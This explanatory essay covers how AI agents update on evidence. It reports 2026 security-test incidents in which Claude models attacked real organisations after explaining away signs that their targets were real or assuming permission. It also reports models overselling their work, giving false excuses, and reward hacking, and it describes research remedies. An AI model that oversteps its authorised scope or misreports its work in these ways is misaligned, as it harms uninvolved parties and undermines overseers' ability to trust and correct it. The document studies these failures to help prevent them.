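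All seven models were better at restoring health than at finding the fault. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus diagnosed only 11 and Sonnet seven. A change to one gene can compensate for a fault in another, so an agent can restore an organism while holding a false belief about the cause, and measuring only restoration would not reveal the error.

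The agents usually had the evidence they needed. For 43 of the 60 organisms in the full study, the initial symptoms fitted more than one fault, but some available experiment could distinguish the true fault from a rival. Agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of their sessions with these organisms, but diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of those sessions. They typically ran 16 more experiments after first seeing such a result, so they had time to use it.

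Gogleva and colleagues tested where the reasoning failed by giving each model records of real sessions, nearly all from Opus 4.6, with different amounts of help. When the models were given two possible faults and what each predicted for every experiment, they chose correctly between 88% and 100% of the time, so they could find the decisive result in a long record and interpret it. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, their accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%.

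Calculating a likelihood ratio requires knowing what each hypothesis predicts. These models could compare predictions with a result, but often couldn't produce the predictions. They also had trouble recognising when a result favoured neither fault, and usually picked the one whose prediction was slightly closer, even when the difference was smaller than the measurement noise. The models planning chemistry experiments over-reacted to new results in a similar way.

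Agents that search for documents can also fail at several stages. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a wrong hypothesis at the start. Depending on the model, they retrieved less evidence against it, opened less of what they retrieved, or opened the evidence and still answered wrongly.

More capable models will probably be better at working out what a hypothesis predicts, so this kind of failure should become less common as capability grows. Reliance on prior knowledge instead of the data may not. A more capable model will usually be able to answer more questions before it opens a file, and because most of those answers are right, neglecting the data will seldom hurt its results.

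## How Claude models misread evidence in the 2026 security-test incidents

Several AI agents did real damage in security tests by disregarding evidence about where they were. Anthropic had told some Claude models that they were in a closed simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected. The models broke into real organisations' systems while looking for the answer to an exercise.

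The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model reads a fictional scenario and has to find secret information on another machine. Breaking in is the point, so the models did nothing wrong by attacking the fictional targets. The prompts did not say which systems were off limits. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched its records and found three incidents. It later found a fourth. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, and each run included 10 to 34 hours of active work.

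### From mistaken belief to biased reasoning

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic initially attributed the incidents mainly to a false belief. It said the models had read that they had no internet access and so, "arguably reasonably", took real systems for parts of the exercise. The company considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also saw a hopeful pattern, because the oldest of the three models had carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest had stopped.

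Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It found that the models showed biased reasoning, reading evidence selectively in a way that justified an action they already favoured, and recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even when this could lead to harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed.

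An agent that is falsely told it is in a simulation can reasonably believe so for a while. Suppose its instructions lead it to give odds of 10,000 to 1 that it is in a simulation. Ten independent observations, each four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would multiply the odds that it is on the real internet by about a million. The agent should then think the real internet is about 100 times more likely than a simulation. The runs contained hundreds of observations, but these are not independent if the simulation might be an excellent copy of the internet, because such a copy would produce nearly all of them. Whether the models' belief was excusable therefore depends on how they handled the evidence, which Anthropic tested in several ways.

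### What Mythos 5 could recognise

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software on the public internet during a run of almost 1,900 actions. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model then entered a real security company's database.

Early in the run, the model wrote that this plan would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if the internet was real. It then dismissed this concern because it did not recognise the genuine certificate authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and because it took the systems' date of 2026 as proof that someone had staged them. The date probably looked wrong because the model's training data came from an earlier time. An agent whose prior gives too little weight to the possibility that time has passed since its training will treat a correct date as evidence that a system is fake.

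To test whether Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the tool outputs from the run (the results of running commands or opening pages), one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly described an output as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation at 72% of actions and did not consider whether the output was real at 27%.

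The difference between 79% and 1% overstates the bias. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each output was real, whereas nobody asked the model during the run. The copies also had not read the false statement that there was no internet access, and that statement would make even an ideal reasoner more inclined to suspect a simulation. Still, the test shows that Mythos 5 could recognise most of the evidence but failed to use that ability. When it took a view during the run, it concluded that it was in a simulation more than 98% of the time.

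The model also treated some signs that its environment was real as evidence that it was simulated. When it found a large number of genuine internet addresses, it concluded that the simulation was very elaborate. When outside systems installed its software, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. If every realistic detail only shows how good the simulation is, no observation can count against the belief that it is a simulation. The model could still have looked for something a simulation would get wrong, but it never tested the question systematically. To carry out its plan, it also searched for money and a phone number, which few exercises would require.

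### How its answers changed during the run

Anthropic asked the model at many points in the record whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the harmful plan, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. The figure was around 60% until about action 170, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the software was released at about action 1,400. Evidence that the systems were real accumulated throughout, so the model's stated belief moved in the wrong direction.

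Part of the change seems to come from what information was still available to the model. In a run this long, software periodically compresses the earlier record into a summary so that the model can continue. After the first compression, the model's acknowledgements fell to almost zero. After the second, they jumped to about 40% before settling around 30%. Compression adds no evidence about the outside world, so an agent that updated properly should not have changed its beliefs much either time, unless the summary had lost something important.

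The wording of the question also affected the model's answers. The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise. It acknowledged harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action (13%) than at other times (17%), but this difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

When researchers asked the model why it was continuing after it had admitted a small chance of real harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researcher pointed out that it had said it would not take the step against a real target, the model replied that the 5% had been a "lazy hedge" and that the true figure was 1% to 2% or less.

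That exchange contained no evidence about the target. The researcher had only shown that the model's belief, stated principle and plan were inconsistent, and the model resolved the inconsistency by changing the belief. The entrenched models in the slope test also moved towards their existing view without new information, but here the model was preserving a course of action as well as an opinion.

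### Changing what the model saw

A better way to separate belief from action is to edit the record, restart the model from that point and see what it does. Anthropic did this at two points in the Mythos 5 run, one shortly before the model did anything harmful and one as it was about to commit to its plan. The researchers added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine-looking security details, in some replays and signs of a simulation in others.

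When the researchers added signs of reality at the later point, the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays whatever the researchers had added. At the earlier point, it did so in about 74% to 89% of replays, and neither kind of sign had a clear effect. In one replay the model wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

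The researchers then inserted a line stating that the system was a live machine on the public internet and not a copy. The model never went ahead with its original plan after reading this line, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to carry out the same plan. The model could act on the difference between real and simulated targets, but only when the record was unambiguous.

Another experiment used an instruction instead of evidence. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns of the model's own activity followed it.

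| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

The instruction was still valid three turns later, and the model could still read it. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action because it has already been following it, and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it examined in depth. Momentum could also bias how a model reads evidence. If a long record treats the environment as simulated, the model may default to describing new output that way too.

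These replays are also limited because they start partway through a run that already contains bad decisions. They therefore measure whether the model will abandon a course of action, which may be harder than not starting it. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single rate, because every condition in an experiment began with the same history.

Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a written description. The model explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the tool's description included a signal that the environment was real. The model may have had doubts it did not write down. But the tool's descriptions can include things that aren't there, and some of them have an innocent explanation. One said the model was "building a justification for continuing" while the model was writing an argument that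 the environment was simulated, which could be a plain description of the text. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state, and it found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was dishonest.

### When the internet access was deliberate

A configuration error does not explain a separate incident with the same model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access for a capture-the-flag challenge. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the model's 43 runs included such actions.

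In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and deceived the project's maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

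Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that in this run the model described the project's maintainers as part of the simulation but other people in the same conversation as real. No obvious evidence separated the two groups, but the model's plan required deceiving only the maintainers. A general belief about its environment can't easily explain this selective reasoning.

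Anthropic replayed this run too. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that, from one point shortly before the attack, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. A warning in the model's own notes that its actions could harm real people cut Mythos 5's rate to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this only to 5%.

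AISI's own experiments support the same conclusion. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that telling the model its target was a real person uninvolved in the test did not reduce how often it attacked. In the earlier incident, a plain statement stopped the original plan every time, but the researchers inserted it before the model had committed itself. Evidence seems to have influenced Mythos 5 much more before it began a harmful course of action than afterwards. The two sets of experiments also differ in other ways, including the task and the wording of the warnings, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

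### The model that investigated

Another incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. Partway through the exercise, the test environment automatically shut down the machine the model was supposed to attack. The model went looking for its target and reached the real internet. Unlike Mythos 5, it then tried to find out where it was. It used about 50,000 tokens on the question and ran experiments, but wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet.

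The model had mixed evidence about whether it was on the real internet. It found security certificates that exactly matched the genuine ones, but some replies came back faster than it thought possible over a real connection. When the researchers showed these observations one at a time to a separate copy of the model, the copy judged that 66% of them pointed to the real internet. During the run, the model had judged that 31% pointed to the real internet and 38% to a simulation, considered 24% ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5, because the model was explicitly considering the question at the time, and it shows a real but more moderate bias. The model reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of replays, so the error was not limited to one run.

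Acting on that conclusion, the model broke into the systems of an unrelated company. Much later it recognised the company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic had treated this as the behaviour it most wanted to see. But when the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

If the model's 5.5% chance of stopping applied independently to each stretch of ten actions, the model would stop within 200 actions about two times in three. But if the same reasoning led it to continue every time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

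The model's written conclusion strongly influenced its actions, and the fault lay mostly in how it reached that conclusion. It backed away in every replay when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, in none when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated, and in 14% when the opening was neutral.

The model's drive to finish the task also seems to have affected its search for evidence. In some replays, the researchers gave it only unambiguous signs that the systems were real. It interpreted them correctly and left those systems alone, but it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. An agent that keeps searching until it finds an acceptable target will eventually mistake a real one for a simulated one, even if it judges each case fairly well.

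The model behaved very differently when the researchers added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then gave up in every replay that began when its original target disappeared, and in 40% of replays that began when it was considering whether the internet was real. The evidence had not changed, but the model no longer needed a false belief in order to have something to do.

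When the researchers later suggested to the model that its reading of the evidence had been biased, it always agreed at least partly, and in 28% of its answers it also decided that the environment was real. When they asked whether it would take its next step if it were certain that the target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 it continued the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was not real.

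### The model that assumed permission

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When it couldn't solve its exercise by attacking the intended target, it searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It attacked that company in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it copied and altered users' records. In its reasoning, it plainly described a real website with real users.

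When the researchers asked whether the company was real, the model said yes 89% of the time. When they asked whether it had permission to enter the company's systems, it said yes 75% of the time. It guessed that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise. Its only evidence for this was the name and the fact that it could reach the site.

On average, the model assigned a 47% probability to an arrangement with a real company, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company that had nothing to do with the exercise. An agent that sees a one-in-four chance of harming an uninvolved company should at least look for more evidence. But in replays of important moments, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

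The model did respond to evidence about whether it had permission. In unedited replays, it acted against the real company about 69% of the time. A record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%), as one would expect if the model already accepted that the company was real. A notice on the site prohibiting access reduced the rate to about 23%, and most of those cases involved only reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

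The model also changed its stated view after one more question. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it did not have permission. It had not thought to ask this itself.

Anthropic has examined the fourth incident, from January, in less depth. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it entered an outside party's systems. It treated those systems as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps, though it never described them as simulated. It raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unconnected with the exercise in only 1% of the steps.

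### Failing to update or failing to care

Mythos 5 may have failed to update, and acted harmfully because it sincerely but wrongly believed that nobody could get hurt. Or it may have known enough to stop but given too little weight to the harm. We can't tell which from an agent's choices alone, as the earlier argument about doubled probabilities and halved values showed.

The experiments narrow the possibilities. Suppose that completing the task is worth 1 to the model, that harming a real stranger costs c, and that the model thinks the stranger is real with probability p. It does best by its own values to go ahead only if

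$$p \times c < 1$$

If c is 100, it should stop as soon as p exceeds 1%, so going ahead at a stated 5% would be a mistake by its own standard. If c is only 1.1, it will go ahead until it is about 91% sure that the stranger is real. If c is less than 1, it will go ahead even if it is certain that the stranger is real.

The model dropped its original plan after a plain statement that a machine was live, which is evidence that it was not completely indifferent. When the signs were weaker, it said that the target might be real but did not change its behaviour, which suggests that it did not care much. An agent with a c slightly above 1 would behave this way. So would an agent that cared a great deal but said that the target might be real without believing it. The second explanation is harder to defend in the AISI incident, because the model often acknowledged that it would cause harm and then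 continued.

Neither interpretation explains why the effect of the scope reminder faded within three turns. The reminder contained no evidence about whether anything was real, and nothing had happened to change what the model valued. A fixed belief combined with fixed values can't produce this pattern, but momentum can, and it may better describe much of the run.

The excuses also suggest that Mythos 5 cared about harm enough to bias its reasoning, but not enough to stop. A model that did not care at all would have had no obvious reason to claim that its victims were simulated, yet Mythos 5 kept returning to that claim and even lowered its estimate when a researcher pointed out the conflict. On this view, its biased beliefs and its weak concern are parts of the same fault. This explanation is tentative, because the text a model writes may accompany its actions without causing them.

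Whichever account is right, lack of ability was not the main problem. Mythos 5 could identify real systems when it saw the evidence in isolation, and the internal model could recognise its own bias when someone asked. Both models could carry out complicated plans over many hours. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model was pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task, and no model tried to hide evidence of its actions.

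### Whether bias falls as capability rises

To compare more models, Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios that tempt a model to explain away a prohibition or a sign that its target is real. It ran each scenario five times per model, and another model graded the reasoning from 1 (least biased) to 10 (most biased). In a separate simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits, Anthropic counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action.

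| Model | Average bias score | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | between about 4.7 and 5.9 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 4.6 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 4.6 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.4 | not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 4.0 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.7 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 33% |

The newest models have the lowest bias scores, and one of them, Mythos 5.1, is the most capable model Anthropic tested. This counts against the idea that greater capability makes a model better at fooling itself. But Mythos 5, the model that did the most harm, had a higher bias score than the earlier Mythos Preview, so a new model does not always read evidence as fairly as the last. Anthropic attributes the general improvement to changes in training, including more alignment training, and not to greater capability.

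Bias scores also predict harm poorly. Opus 4.6 reasoned with more bias than Mythos 5 but took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often. The scenarios differ, and harm depends on a model's willingness to persist as well as its beliefs. In replays of the original incidents, Opus 5 declined to take the next step in every replay of the Mythos 5 run but in almost none of the internal model's run. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, declined about 85% of the time in replays of the internal model's run.

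These comparisons are hard to interpret. In the simulated exercise, every model that did serious harm had first described its environment, or at least the people in it, as fake, which was true. A model that detects a clumsy imitation has read the evidence correctly, though it may still be wrong to conclude that harmful actions are acceptable there. The automated tester also tries hard to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Anthropic wrote the 12 scenarios after seeing where Mythos 5 and other models had gone wrong, which could make later models look better than they would in a new kind of situation.

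Training may have taught the models to lean towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure where they are, because many of Claude's training environments are simulated. If 999 of every 1,000 environments were simulated, prior odds of 999 to 1 in favour of a simulation would be accurate during training but far too high once the model is deployed. However, Anthropic did not trace the errors to a single cause. Its classifiers flagged milder forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of recent models' training episodes, and the rate did not rise as training went on. The most common form was the argument that a test would not check for a violation. The claim that "this isn't real" made up only 0.5% of the flagged cases for Mythos 5.

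Language models graded most of the answers and reasoning, and Anthropic's staff could not check every grade by hand. The company is more confident in comparisons between conditions, such as a fresh reminder against an old one, than in any single rate, so a figure like the 1% for Mythos 5 is less reliable than the comparison it comes from. The evidence also includes the models' own accounts, which changed with the wording of the question, and a model may not know why it acted. Anthropic still says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

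Few independent checks exist so far. AISI's investigation supports the main findings for one incident. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the four earlier incidents with access to transcripts and staff, but by early November 2026 it had published only on other questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's own report. METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is separate from its investigation of the incidents (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

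### Overselling in ordinary work

Few people ask a model to break into anything, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour in these incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, but a milder form may be common there. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes long experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult projects. The models often exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems and declared a task finished when parts of it were missing. They were most likely to skip the trickier parts, where a user could not immediately tell whether the work was complete.

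When the user asks whether the model has followed all the instructions, it typically says at once that it has not, a pattern that closely resembles the incidents. The model can evidently compare its work with the instructions, just as Opus 4.7 could work out that it lacked permission, but it doesn't do so, or doesn't report the result, until someone asks. When another AI reviewing the work challenges it, the model is more likely to offer excuses, such as a time limit that does not exist.

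Such reports can also mislead other systems. A separate copy of the model assesses fairly simple work reasonably well if the user tells it not to trust the existing descriptions. On harder work, the reviewer sometimes updates on a persuasive but distorted write-up and concludes that the first model accomplished something it did not.

The essay reports one person's impressions, mostly from very hard tasks on which agents worked alone for long periods. Its author says that such use makes the problems more common and more visible. In many cases, he finds it hard to tell whether the model lacked the ability or misused it. He does not think the models have hidden goals of their own. He attributes the problems to developers rewarding work that looks successful, which is different from work that is successful when tasks are hard to check.

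If that is right, the problem should shrink first where people can easily see it. Redwood Research estimates about a 70% chance that the behaviour it describes will be greatly reduced within a year. It thinks something similar will very likely persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree about the answer.

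## Designing capable systems that respond to evidence

If models oversell their work because developers reward whatever looks successful, developers could change what they reward, for example by rewarding how well a model updates on evidence. This training would require examples of good updating. In simple settings, a computer program can produce them by applying Bayes' rule exactly.

### Copying a program that updates correctly

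Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built such a setting around booking flights. A language model assists a simulated user for five rounds. In each round it sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The user then reveals which flight she prefers, but never says what she cares about. For each feature, she can have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. This makes 624 possible users, excluding the one with no preferences at all.

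If a user turns down a $100 flight that takes over ten hours with two stops and picks a $750 non-stop flight of under four and a half hours, she may dislike long flights, stops, or both, and one choice isn't enough to tell which. A program called the Bayesian Assistant starts by assigning equal probability to all 624 sets of preferences, then shifts probability towards the ones that fit each choice. It picks the user's preferred flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

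Most of the language models hardly learned from the user's choices. The three smallest scored between 36% and 38% after both the first and last rounds. The best of the eight models reached 58%, and people who played the assistant reached 47%. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor giving them thirty rounds made a meaningful difference.

Qiu and colleagues then trained the three small models to imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its many wrong ones. For comparison, they trained other copies to recommend the flight the user actually preferred. They trained only on flights but also tested the models on choosing hotels and on an online shop with real products. The table gives final-round accuracy for one model, Gemma 2 9B.

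| What the model learned to imitate | Flights | Hotels | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no extra training) | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| The user's actual choices | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| The Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |

The other two models showed the same order on every task. Surprisingly, models learned better from the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong, than from a teacher that always gives the correct answer. A likely reason is that two users with identical histories can prefer different flights next, and nothing in the history explains the difference. The correct answers therefore reflect a lot that a learner could not have worked out from the history, whereas the Bayesian Assistant's guesses depend only on the evidence so far.

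In tests with 500 real people, by contrast, the untrained models did well from the start but did not improve over the rounds. Most people like cheap flights, so a model can do well by assuming that everyone does. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes this shortcut as typical. The research agents that answered biology questions without using the data had a similar advantage. The models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses did improve over the rounds and beat the Bayesian Assistant itself, probably because they coped better when people chose against their own stated preferences.

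A model could imitate good updating without having the beliefs that would justify it. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested for this in the same models. They inserted a different belief about the user into a model's internal activity and checked whether its recommendation changed exactly when it should. The model that had learned from the Bayesian Assistant passed this test 77% of the time. The model that had learned from the users' actual choices passed 52% of the time, close to chance.

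Tsvilodub and colleagues also decoded each model's beliefs and had an ordinary program choose a flight from them. For the model taught by the Bayesian Assistant, this raised agreement with the Assistant only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already using nearly everything the researchers could decode. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it had useful information about the user that it didn't use in its recommendations. The researchers still decline to call the better model a genuine Bayesian decision maker, because its beliefs only partly controlled what it recommended.

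Research agents often notice a result and don't act on it, so a training method that ties action more closely to belief is promising. But the flight assistant has nothing to gain from a false belief about its user. Mythos 5 could already recognise real systems when it saw the evidence in isolation, and it isn't clear that more practice at inference would have made it stop. The trained models also had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the method would help larger models or ones trained to reason at length.

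### Rewarding a model for giving up

Mythos 5 needed its surroundings to be a simulation so that it could continue its task. A developer can try to remove that need through training. In what it calls alignment environments, Anthropic makes an ordinary training task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

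To measure the effect of alignment environments, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of them. The midway copy had averaged 5.2 on Anthropic's simulated scenarios for biased reasoning, where lower scores are better. The released Mythos 5, which had the usual training, averaged 4.1, and the version trained with the wider range of environments averaged 2.8.

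Anthropic had early versions of a few of these environments when it first trained Mythos 5. It trained one version of the model with them and one without, and released the one without. Employees found that version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the environments made a model lazy. The released version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Anthropic now calls the decision a mistake and no longer thinks the environments were a particular cause of laziness. It had also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions when training the released version. That could have discouraged the model from checking its assumptions, so the missing environments may not explain the whole difference in scores.

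The company still doesn't know why Mythos 5 reasoned with so much bias. One possible cause is a set of broken computer tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable. In about 0.025% of all its training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest on a mock website or application and excused it on the grounds that nothing there was real. For example, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card and gave the excuse that it was in a sandbox anyway. But on tasks of this kind, the behaviour fell from 0.65% of episodes to 0.14% over the course of training, so the training did not obviously reward it.

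Anthropic also suspects reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to do this, then put it in a simplified simulation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The variant attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. Training on flawed tasks can therefore make a model more willing to cross boundaries. This is a good reason to fix the tasks, but it doesn't establish what went wrong with Mythos 5.

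The main doubt about alignment environments is that they may teach a model only to stop, rather than to read evidence fairly. Stopping might have been enough in the security tests, since the internal research model usually gave up once it had permission to. But practice at accepting failure may not help a research agent that keeps its answer after someone reverses the data, because that agent faces no obstacle. A model could also learn to give up whenever a task is hard, so developers have to mix impossible tasks with hard but solvable ones. One advantage of these environments is that the reward depends on the model's actions rather than its stated reasons, so the model is under less pressure to hide biased reasoning.

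### Separating prediction from goals

A more radical remedy is to build a system that has no task to finish. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would not choose actions to achieve a goal, so it should have no favoured course of action to justify.

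The design keeps many theories in play and does not commit to the best one. Suppose that a company's AI agent wants to change the controls of a chemical plant. A theory with 90% of the probability gives the change a 1% chance of causing an accident, and a theory with the remaining 10% gives it a 60% chance. The overall risk is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.069$$

or about 7%. If the company blocks anything with a risk above 2%, it will block the change. A system that relied only on its favourite theory would report 1% and let the change through. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI in this way, as a guardrail on agents that other people build.

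Their paper sets out a research plan rather than a finished system, and in 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to pursue the plan. In the flight experiments, Qiu and colleagues tested a very small version of the same idea, in which a language model supplies beliefs and a separate program decides. They had the user ask the model to rate, for example, how much she cared about price from 1 to 5, and then calculated the best flight from the answers. This generally worked better than asking the model for a recommendation. But someone must write down in advance which facts matter and how they determine the best choice, which is easy for flights and very hard for a chemical plant.

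Removing the goal removes a motive for bias but leaves the problem of the misspecified prior. If none of the theories includes the way the plant can explode, the average estimated risk will be low and the guardrail will approve the change. A predictor that learns from human writing or human ratings may also learn to say what people like to hear. And a user can turn a predictor into something close to an agent by asking it at each step which action is most likely to succeed.

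### Rewarding forecasts

Future events can settle questions on which human graders disagree or share a mistake. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests having models forecast things they have not seen and working to improve those forecasts. AI systems could write and settle large numbers of forecasting questions automatically. Developers could also train a capable model only on old data and test its long-range forecasts against what has happened since.

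A suitable score leaves the model nothing to gain by exaggerating. If an event has a true chance p and the model says q, its expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The expected score is smallest, and therefore best, when the forecast q equals the true probability p. For an event with a 70% chance, a model that predicts 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and one that predicts 95% has an expected score of about 0.27.

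A model that learned calibration from world events might also judge its own work more accurately, but this is still an open question. The transfer from flights to hotels and shopping is mildly encouraging, though in all three tasks the model was estimating another person's preferences. Unlike a forecaster predicting an election, a model reporting on its own work may be able to influence the verdict, for example by giving a reviewer a persuasive account of unfinished code.

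A model can influence whether its work succeeds, too. If developers rewarded it only for predicting its own success accurately, it could announce that it would fail, do nothing, and get a perfect score every time. They can prevent this by rewarding the work as well. Suppose a model earns one point for success, minus its Brier score, and that it has a chance s of succeeding if it tries. If it tries and reports s honestly, it can expect

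$$s - s(1-s) = s^2$$

A model that fails on purpose and predicts its failure scores 0, so it does better to try. If it has a 50% chance of success, for example, it scores 0.25 on average by trying.

Training a model to forecast its own success depends on a grader who can tell whether the work succeeded. If the grader passes half of all polished failures, the model will learn to predict what the grader accepts. Its forecasts will look calibrated against the grades but will overestimate how often the work succeeds. Forecasting is therefore most useful as a training signal on tasks whose results eventually become clear, and least useful on the hard-to-check tasks where Redwood Research expects overselling to last longest.

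Another reason Forethought favours forecasting is that it hopes developers can improve AI systems' ability to understand and predict the world faster than their ability to build new technology. Building usually gives quicker and clearer feedback, so that ability tends to improve anyway. Without deliberate effort, AI systems might become very good at inventing things before they are good at predicting whether releasing those inventions would be a disaster.

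### Keeping a record of beliefs

Developers can also change the procedure a model must follow without changing the model itself. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which requires a research agent to enter every hypothesis, with a probability and a testable prediction, in a register from which nobody can delete entries. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence, and a computed result counts only if the agent certifies that the method was sound. It can declare a hypothesis supported once the probability reaches 80% and refuted once it falls to 20%. Otherwise it has to shelve the hypothesis and give a reason.

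The researchers asked agents built on GPT-5.5 to find out which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces prefers, and why. The agents knew some chemistry but could not look up how the model behaved. On one task, an agent gave a textbook-style explanation a 50% probability, then lowered it to 14% after testing. It gave a refined version 58%, which fell to 18%. Another idea started at 45%, rose to 83% after two tests and became part of the final rule. On each task, the agent checked its final rule by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined.

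A record of an agent's probabilities lets an outsider check the size of each update. If an agent goes from 45% to 83% after two tests, its odds have moved from about 0.8 to about 4.9, so it must have treated the combined results as about six times more likely if the hypothesis was true than if it was false. A chemist can then ask whether the results justify that ratio. With an ordinary log, she would first have to work out what the agent believed at each point.

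The researchers compared these agents with ones that had planning tools instead, running each kind three times. The planning agents spent 83% of their classified steps on tests and never revised a stated belief. The comparison partly favours the protocol because of how updates were counted. The researchers counted an update whenever an agent used the protocol's tool to change a probability, but they relied on a language model to find updates in the planning agents' free text. The experiment also compared only how the agents worked, not how accurate their conclusions were.

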